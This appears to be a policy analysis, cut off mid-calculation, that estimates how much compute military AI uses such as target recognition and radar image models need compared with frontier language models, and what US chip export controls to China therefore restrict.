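# Compute Requirements of Military AI Compared with Frontier Models

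## Measuring compute, and what export controls withhold

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in images, sort intercepted signals, steer drones, schedule repairs and draft intelligence reports. These tasks all need compute, a term for both the amount of calculation a task requires and the hardware capacity available to do it. The most capable hardware is a few types of data-centre chip, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. This policy is a form of compute denial, which means withholding advanced chips, or remote access to them, to limit what a country can do with AI.

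US officials justify the restrictions in large part by naming things that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, might do with the chips, but the PLA may not need those chips to do them. An embargo makes it hard to build a model that takes ten thousand advanced chips to train, but not one that a single workstation can train over a weekend, however dangerous the weapon that carries it. The effect of the controls on each use depends on its headroom, which is the compute a military can still obtain under the controls divided by the compute the use needs. The controls leave the military short of compute for a use with headroom below one, and hardly matter for a use with headroom of a thousand.

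### The uses named in the rules

The original list comes from an October 2022 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules. The bureau stated that China was using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", and for autonomous systems "used for cognitive electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, and jamming". Cognitive electronic warfare uses software that learns from the signals it receives to jam and to resist jamming. The bureau separately named weapons design, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of citizens. The rule introduced a presumption of denial for most applications to sell the listed chips to China.

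A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added more military uses to the list, including "automatic target recognition, autopiloting, missile fusion", unmanned combat systems, battlefield awareness, cyber attacks and guidance for hypersonic platforms. In 2022 the bureau had linked the chips to military uses more or less directly, but in 2023 it described chips that can train frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, and said those models had the greatest potential for advanced warfare.

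That argument is that frontier models need advanced chips, and that the military uses need frontier models or at least work much better with them. The second claim is plausible for planning and decision support. For an autopilot or a target seeker, it is an assumption that the bureau gave no figures to support.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, addressed this weakness in February 2024, when the bureau invited comments. Their *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), which represents their own views, points out that the listed uses cover AI systems with very different hardware needs. Training a cutting-edge, large general-purpose model at reasonable cost took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, which made enforcement "relatively tractable". The best models built for one application, such as image classification,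 robotic navigation or code generation, took tens to hundreds of chips.

The difference matters because of smuggling. The same authors estimated that by 2025 buyers linked to China might smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. That supply would constrain a frontier developer but would be far more than enough for a team that needs two hundred chips. They also said that developers could train many application-specific models fairly cheaply on hardware outside the controls, such as gaming graphics cards.

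CNAS sorted kinds of AI system rather than the individual uses on the bureau's list, so a use-by-use answer requires calculation. Target recognition is a branch of image classification, and autopiloting is close to robotic navigation, so both probably belong with the systems that need the least compute. Planning and decision support look more like work for a large language model. Electronic warfare and logistics have no obvious counterpart among the CNAS examples. The chip counts also date from early 2024, and CNAS expected application-specific models to become more relevant to the capabilities that the bureau wants to restrict.

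### Units and formulas

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total work in a task is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 and a convenient yardstick, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. No real job reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The share of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large, well-run training job.

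A GPU-hour is one data-centre AI chip working for one hour. The figure means little without the name of the chip. For the H100 at 40% utilisation the conversion is:

989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 0.40 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

Published speeds for the same chip can differ by a factor of four, depending on how operations are counted. The basic step in AI arithmetic multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) counts this multiply–accumulate step as two operations, as is usual, but many engineers count it as one. Nvidia's newer chips can also skip part of the work when at least two of every four values are zero, and sales material often gives the doubled "sparse" rate. The 989 trillion figure above is the rate without skipping, with each step counted as two operations.

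Three rules of thumb turn a description of a model into FLOP:

- Training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens.
- Running a language model takes about 2 × active parameters for each token.
- Training an image model takes about 3 × forward cost × images × passes.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that it reads and writes. The 2 in the second formula again comes from the multiply–accumulate step, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust every parameter. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the 6 in the training formula is 2 for the forward pass plus 4 for the backward pass. Similarly, the 3 in the image formula counts the forward pass (the FLOP to process one image once)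 as one unit and the backward pass as two. "Passes" in that formula are the number of times that training goes through the whole image collection. Many current language models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, on any given token. For those models, the training formula should also use the active count.

Rough estimates for two hypothetical models, based on round inputs, show how widely training compute varies. A language model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 42,000 H100-hours, or not quite two days on a thousand H100s, and well over a hundred times less compute than a frontier training run. An image model with a forward cost of 10^10 FLOP, trained on a million images in 100 passes, takes 3 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 100 = 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two hours on a single H100. Small models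 often use a large chip inefficiently, but even at 10% utilisation instead of 40%, the job would finish within nine hours.

The formulas are accurate to within about a factor of two. They leave out, for example, the extra compute needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. This error is tolerable here because the two uses differ by a factor of 20,000.

### Training, development and deployment

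Commentators most often cite training compute, the FLOP used in the run that produces the finished model. It is one of three compute budgets, and for military purposes it is often not the largest.

Development compute covers the experiments, failed runs and tests around the final run. No formula predicts it, since it depends on how many ideas a team tries and how large each trial is. It can be a heavy burden for a frontier developer, but a thousand complete training runs of the image model above would take roughly 2,100 H100-hours, or three months on one chip.

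Deployment compute, also called inference compute, is the capacity needed to run the finished model. It is a rate, measured in FLOP/s, and it scales with the workload. If the 10-billion-parameter language model handles a billion tokens a day at 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, the daily load is 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 14 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Writing text one token at a time usually achieves far less than 40%, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory. At 10%, the load would occupy two to three H100s around the clock.

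Running a language model has used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Here that means 3 trillion tokens, or about eight years at a billion a day. For the image model, the equivalent point is 300 million images. A video camera at 30 frames a second produces 2.6 million frames a day, so 116 cameras would reach that total in a day if the model processed every frame. A military that analyzes a lot of video therefore needs much more compute to run models than to train them, and a limit on training runs would leave most of its demand unrestricted.

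On-board compute, the processing done inside a drone, missile, aircraft or satellite, has hard limits of power, weight and heat, whereas a data centre can add chips until money or electricity runs out. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, more than a small drone can spare, so designers of on-board systems choose small processors and small models whether or not exports are restricted. On-board models are still trained on the ground, usually on ordinary servers. Because training and on-board processing use separate supplies of hardware, an export control on one does little to restrict the other.

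### What the thresholds catch

The controls apply to chips according to their performance. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operation rate, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones gets the same TPP in either format.

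For the H100 the sum is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with advanced transistors. The H100 has 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. The 2023 thresholds for data-centre chips were these:

| Control paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
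| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Exporters needed a licence for chips in the upper paragraph. Chips in the lower paragraph could go to China under a licence exception if the exporter first notified the bureau and the bureau did not object. The H100 has more than three times the first threshold and would also be covered by the second.

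Without the density test, a Chinese buyer could get around the TPP limit by ordering a larger number of smaller chips that together match a restricted one. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4, so the density test would restrict it. A tenth of an H100, however, would have a TPP of about 1,580, just under the 1,600 floor below which the density test doesn't apply. A buyer could in principle assemble large machines from such chips, but they would need much more wiring, and traffic between chips would be slower.

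The floor, a TPP of 1,600, corresponds to 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while the image model above needs 0.3 trillion to process 30 frames a second. Even with poor utilisation and a far heavier model, a drone can do a good deal of image recognition on a processor that falls below these thresholds. The bureau also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, including many gaming cards. CNAS called distinguishing these chips from data-centre chips to some extent intractable.

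TPP is a measure for AI, and it is poorly suited to weapons simulation, one of the bureau's original concerns. Simulating a nuclear explosion or the airflow around a hypersonic missile requires high-precision arithmetic, typically on 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. AI training tolerates 16 bits or fewer. The H100 peaks at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate, and its TPP would be under 4,300 if only those operations counted. The gap between 16-bit and 64-bit performance has been widening. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit performance took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. The 2022 rule addressed weapons simulation partly through a separate control on items destined for Chinese supercomputers. Such simulation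 may well be a good reason to restrict hardware, but its compute needs cannot be inferred from a comparison with AI models.

### How the controls stand in December 2026

Chips above the thresholds still need a licence for export to China, but the US government has become willing to grant some. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800. A final rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective 15 January, moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the exporter must certify that the sale does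 not breach existing bans on sales to military users or for military uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

The US has approved far more AI chips for China than have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that officials licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records, released by a House committee, are labeled "Approved, not shipped". The committee highlighted four Chinese companies, all of them on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). This is in tension with the non-military condition. In July a Commerce official told Congress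 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

China also restricted imports of the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import permits that Beijing issues case by case. Each company must keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping this generation of chips to China by mid-November, after sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. Licensed exports remain legal, but little is being shipped.

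A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), firms such as Megaspeed International put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The US government acted against this in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which binds at once while the agency still collects comments. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as officials acknowledged in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It came into force on 19 November, and comments close on 19 January 2027.

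*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across linked sites. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced.

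Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, they would deliver an estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP, using the conversion above. That is less than one frontier training run and about 150 times what the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model needs. The ceiling is therefore roughly where the CNAS comment would suggest, above the tens to hundreds of chips that application-specific models needed and below the thousands that frontier models needed. Other rules still bar sales to military users, so the PLA could not rent chips in its own name. But the new threshold by itself will not stop a Chinese contractor from training a specialised model abroad.

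Congress may tighten the rules on sales next. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill. The last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the three measures, not yet law, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

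## What frontier models take to train, develop and run

CNAS estimated in early 2024 that a frontier training run used thousands to tens of thousands of export-controlled chips. Developers have since trained much larger models and learned to get the same results with less compute, so the estimate needs updating before it can be compared with the compute needed for a target-recognition model or a drone autopilot. American developers rarely publish their training compute, so most available figures are outside estimates, and those for the newest models are the least reliable.

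### Training compute of American models

The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. That run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch also calculates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Epoch AI's compute estimates vary a lot in quality. If a developer has disclosed a model's size and training data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, the calculation is simple and probably accurate. For many models the developer has disclosed neither, so Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were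 off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method also tends to overestimate compute for recent models, because newer models need less compute to reach a given score.

A list that Epoch compiled in mid-2025 gives 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for training Grok 3, the only figure above 10^26 that Epoch graded as high-precision. It gives 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but marks that figure as speculative. Epoch reasoned that Opus 4 must have taken more than an earlier, smaller Claude model, which it put at 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 as smaller than Grok 4, which suggests a total below 5 × 10^26.

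On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

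Training now has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and the software strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A total that left out reinforcement learning could mislead, but Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the 10^26 figure includes it, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

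"Most" still leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who replied to that post, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the mid-sized Opus 4 series and cut the guess after Kaplan's article, to a model with about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each of them, or 27 trillion tokens:

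6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

This is one outsider's guess, but it gives an idea of what a model just under Kaplan's threshold might look like. A total of 10^26 FLOP is therefore a reasonable benchmark for a frontier model in late 2026, though the largest runs have been several times bigger. Kaplan's statement is also a reason to doubt Epoch AI's 2025 projection that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

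In chips, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the yardstick works out as follows:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour) ≈ 70 million H100-hours

70 million H100-hours ÷ 2,400 hours in 100 days ≈ 29,000 H100s

These chips and their servers would draw an estimated 43 megawatts, at roughly 1,450 watts per H100. With 10,000 H100s, training would take just under ten months. A foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies about 760 H100s before its supplier needs a licence, and training on that many would take more than ten years. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train mostly in 8 bits might need only 15,000 chips.

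### Research and development

A cluster of 29,000 H100s is a small part of what a frontier developer has. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the total compute of five leading developers at the end of 2025 in H100 equivalents, which convert other chips according to their peak 8-bit speed. The power figures and most of the detail on research come from the accompanying *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026).

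| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Power | Used for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.9 GW | about half |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | no figure | perhaps 1 million chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.4 GW | about 60% of spending |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | no figure | no figure |
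| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | no figure | no figure |

The OpenAI row is the most reliable because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gave nearly the same number of chips. Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors and is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's cloud bill, which was only about 42% of OpenAI's that year. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch had to guess how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI lab. All these totals are also a year old. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, three times its 2025 budget.

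The research half of OpenAI's fleet came to about 900,000 H100 equivalents. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, these chips would deliver an estimated 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, enough for 110 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than one long training run, but even 20% utilisation would provide enough compute for 55 such runs. No developer releases nearly that many frontier models in a year, so most of the capacity must go to other work. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

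Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and an implied $2.7 billion on running them for customers. Epoch AI treats the $4.1 billion as the cost of all research and development compute. Large buyers on long contracts paid about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-hour that year. At those prices, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost an estimated $90 million to $110 million, roughly a fortieth of the $4.1 billion.

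Developers spend so much on experiments because mistakes are expensive to discover during a long training run. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that a lab wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it commits to a large run. Grok 4 may be an example. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that it lacked their algorithmic improvements.

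*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the value of experiments with a simple model in which software progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. The formula comes from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and its exponents are assumptions more than measurements. If they are about right, a lab with as many good researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research compute would progress at 0.1^0.45 ≈ 35% of the rival's pace. That is a serious handicap for a country that wants to lead in AI, but it matters much less to an army that wants to copy a method someone else has already tested and published, since the army can skip most of the experiments.

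### Running the models

Running finished models takes about as much hardware as developing them. The other half of OpenAI's fleet, around 850,000 H100 equivalents, served about a billion people at the end of 2025, or about one chip for every 1,200 users. Even a very large military has only a few million members. If two million people in the PLA used a chatbot as much as OpenAI's customers do, they would need about 1,700 chips at the same ratio. This estimate is crude because many of OpenAI's users ask only a few questions a week, while an intelligence analyst might run software agents all day.

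Starting from the number of tokens is more reliable. Nesov's hypothetical model with 450 billion active parameters needs about 9 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Processing a billion tokens a day would take 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 105 H100s running around the clock at 10% utilisation. The 10-billion-parameter model described earlier needed two or three H100s for the same load.

Memory speed limits how fast models run, so FLOP/s is a poorer guide to running models than to training them. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A chip's total processing performance may therefore understate how well it runs models if its memory is fast, or overstate it if its memory is slow.

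Epoch AI calculates that the five frontier developers above probably had less than half of the world's AI hardware between them at the end of 2025, which leaves many other possible sellers for a buyer with modest needs.

### Chinese models

The best-known Chinese model took a thirtieth of the yardstick. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training formula gives:

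6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. That implies the chips ran at about 33% of their 16-bit peak, so the 40% utilisation assumed here is, if anything, slightly high. The company used 2,048 chips for about two months.

Other Chinese developers had already used more. Epoch's 2025 list gives high-precision estimates of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and 1.1 × 10^25 for Huawei's Pangu Ultra. The highest Chinese figure is 3.6 × 10^25, for GLM-4-Plus from the Beijing company Z.ai, but this is a low-precision estimate and I expect it is too high.

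When Epoch tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, every Chinese model in the sample had needed less compute than its scores implied. The method put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true compute, Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.9 times and Qwen-2 at 1.1 times.

The best available starting point for 2026 is GLM-5, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in February. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, which gives an estimated 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about a fifteenth of 10^26. This estimate excludes reinforcement learning. A hundred-day run of this size would take about 2,000 H100s.

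The difference in results is smaller than the difference in compute. By October 2026 the best open-weight model was a successor, GLM-5.3, which Epoch's *Data Insights* put six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. A developer with roughly a fifteenth of the training compute might be expected to trail by much more than that, though cyber is only one field and perhaps an unusual one.

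### Algorithmic progress

Part of the explanation is that the compute needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. Developers find better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods, and a later model can then match an earlier one with fewer FLOP. To measure this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models from different years that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. On that assumption:

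compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6^t

If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A hundred-day run would need 29,000 H100s today, 4,900 in a year and about 810 in two, which is close to the ceiling of 760 for unlicensed foreign data centres. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the number needed would fall to that ceiling in a little over three years.

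The same arithmetic gives the delay caused by a chip shortage. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must wait for the requirement to fall tenfold, which takes log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years. For GLM-5's factor of fifteen, the delay would be a year and a half. Epoch measured a shorter lag. This could be because the leading American models used well under 10^26 FLOP, because Z.ai used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, or because it trained on the output of stronger models, but the public figures are not enough to tell which.

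If leading developers kept increasing training compute fivefold a year, their runs in two years would be 25 times larger and each FLOP would achieve 36 times as much, for a combined 900-fold gain. The follower would have caught up with today's models but would still be far behind the new ones. Whether that matters depends on the task. A model that can translate intercepted messages well enough remains just as useful to a military when a leading developer builds a better one. But the gap does matter for finding flaws in an opponent's software before the opponent repairs them, because the two sides are competing.

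The sixfold rate is quite uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty because it can improve a model after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A follower with a decent pretrained model, even one downloaded for free, can therefore improve it a lot without repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage.

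Small developers may not get the full benefit, however. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help substantially only in large runs and do little, or even harm, at small scale. In an example with invented numbers, one design cuts compute by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four at 10^25. A rate of improvement measured on large language models is thus a poor guide for an image detector that takes 10^18 FLOP to train, which has little need for the savings anyway.

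### Reference points

The chip counts for training assume a hundred-day run on H100s at 40% utilisation, whatever hardware the developer used. The last row assumes 10% utilisation.

| Reference point | FLOP | H100-hours | H100s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | 960 | worked estimate |
| GLM-5 (2026), without reinforcement learning | 6.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 million | 2,000 | worked estimate |
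| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 15 million | 6,100 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | 18 million | 7,300 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 70 million | 29,000 | Kaplan |
| Grok 4 (2025), largest known run | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | 146,000 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's research fleet at its end-2025 size, over one year | 1.1 × 10^28 | 7.9 billion | 900,000, all year | worked estimate from Epoch AI |
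| Running a model with 450 billion active parameters, a billion tokens a day | 9 × 10^20 a day | 2,500 a day | 105, continuously | worked estimate |

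## Training a target-recognition model

Automatic target recognition software finds and identifies objects of military interest in sensor data. Its training compute is easier to estimate than that of most military AI, because university and defence laboratories, including some PLA ones, publish their methods in detail.

Target-recognition software detects, classifies and tracks objects. Detection means locating an object in an image, usually by drawing a box around it. Classification means naming the object, either broadly (a ship) or precisely (an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer). Tracking means working out which boxes in successive video frames contain the same object. Most current detectors find and name objects in one step, and that step takes nearly all the compute. A basic tracker only predicts where each box will move and matches the predictions to the boxes in the next frame.

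### From a general image model to a detector

Developers usually start by downloading a backbone, a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, which turns an image into a compact description of its shapes and textures. They add a smaller network, called a head, that turns this description into boxes around objects and names for them. People then draw boxes around the targets in a set of images, and the developers fine-tune the detector by continuing its training on these labelled images. Finally, they test it on images held back from training.

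The usual test score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A high score requires both high recall (the share of real objects the detector finds) and high precision (the share of its detections that are right). A common version counts a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

YOLO ("you only look once") detectors pass small filters over the whole image. Transformer detectors cut the image into patches and compare the patches with each other. The first four rows of the table below give the developers' own figures for images of 640 by 640 pixels. The last row is an estimate for a large transformer backbone processing an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into 4,096 patches.

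| Detector | Type | Parameters | FLOP per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, smallest | filters | 2.6 million | 6.5 billion |
| YOLOv8, large | filters | 44 million | 165 billion |
| YOLO11, largest | filters | 57 million | 195 billion |
| RT-DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone | transformer | 42 million | 136 billion |
| Detector on a ViT-L backbone | transformer | 304 million, backbone only | about 4 trillion |

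*Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) reports that transformer detectors scored at least 17% higher than YOLO on a standard test with everyday photographs. But transformers are harder to train and less suited to small drones, and YOLO remained the usual choice in industry.

### The Zhousidun detector

In August 2023 the same team, from the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, found a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun on a public website. The name means "Zeus's Shield" and is the Chinese term for Aegis, the US Navy's air- and missile-defence system. The dataset has 608 photographs and satellite images, mostly of Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, with boxes drawn around the ships' radars and missile launchers. The account that posted it appears to belong to ShanghaiTech University, and the team suspects the publication was an accident. The dataset's purpose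 is unknown, and Gupta and colleagues note that its creator could have been a navy computer scientist or an undergraduate.

They trained a large YOLOv8 detector on 557 of the images, in 200 passes, on ten Nvidia P100s. This was the Berkeley team's hardware, and nobody outside China knows what the dataset's creators used. With the formula for image models, the training compute was an estimated:

3 × (1.65 × 10^11) × 557 × 200 ≈ 5.5 × 10^16 FLOP

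One H100 would finish this training in just over two minutes at 40% utilisation. The ten P100s would need about 50 minutes at 20% of their peak. The P100, released in 2016, has a TPP of about 300, far below the export floor of 1,600. Drawing the boxes probably took longer than the training, since it would take ten hours at a minute per image.

A developer without access to a free backbone would have to train one first. For a YOLO detector of this size, 500 passes through a standard collection of 118,000 photographs would take an estimated 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 21 hours on one H100. That is over 500 times the compute used for fine-tuning. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites Zhousidun as an example of a weapons-related system far below the compute thresholds in US policy.

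### Radar models from Chinese defence laboratories

Much military target recognition uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. SAR images are hard to interpret because they are covered in grainy noise called speckle, and because the same vehicle can look very different from another angle.

The best-documented Chinese work comes from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha. *SARATR-X* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a radar backbone with 66 million parameters. The university's researchers pretrained it without labels by hiding parts of each image and having the network predict features of the missing parts. The training set had 186,600 images from 14 public datasets, and the final model made 600 passes through it. The team used eight RTX 3090 gaming cards.

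The successor, by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, used about 320,000 images, 1,200 passes and eight A800s, a version of Nvidia's A100 made for China. One forward pass of the smaller of its two models takes 10.9 billion multiply–accumulate steps, or 21.8 billion FLOP, which gives an estimated training compute of:

3 × 2 × (1.09 × 10^10) × 320,000 × 1,200 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

The eight A800s could do this in about eight hours at 35% utilisation. If the original SARATR-X needed similar compute per forward pass, its final training took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or half a day on the eight gaming cards at 30% of their peak.

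The newest Chinese radar model comes from the Nanjing Institute of Electronic Technology, which designs military radars. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from the 86-million-parameter version of DINOv2, a free backbone from Meta, and continued its training on more than 360,000 public radar images. The method runs more than ten differently cropped copies of each image through the network, which takes an estimated 10^12 FLOP per image in each pass over the dataset. A hundred passes would take about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

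A more generous budget would be eight A100s for three days. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so at 35% utilisation the chips deliver:

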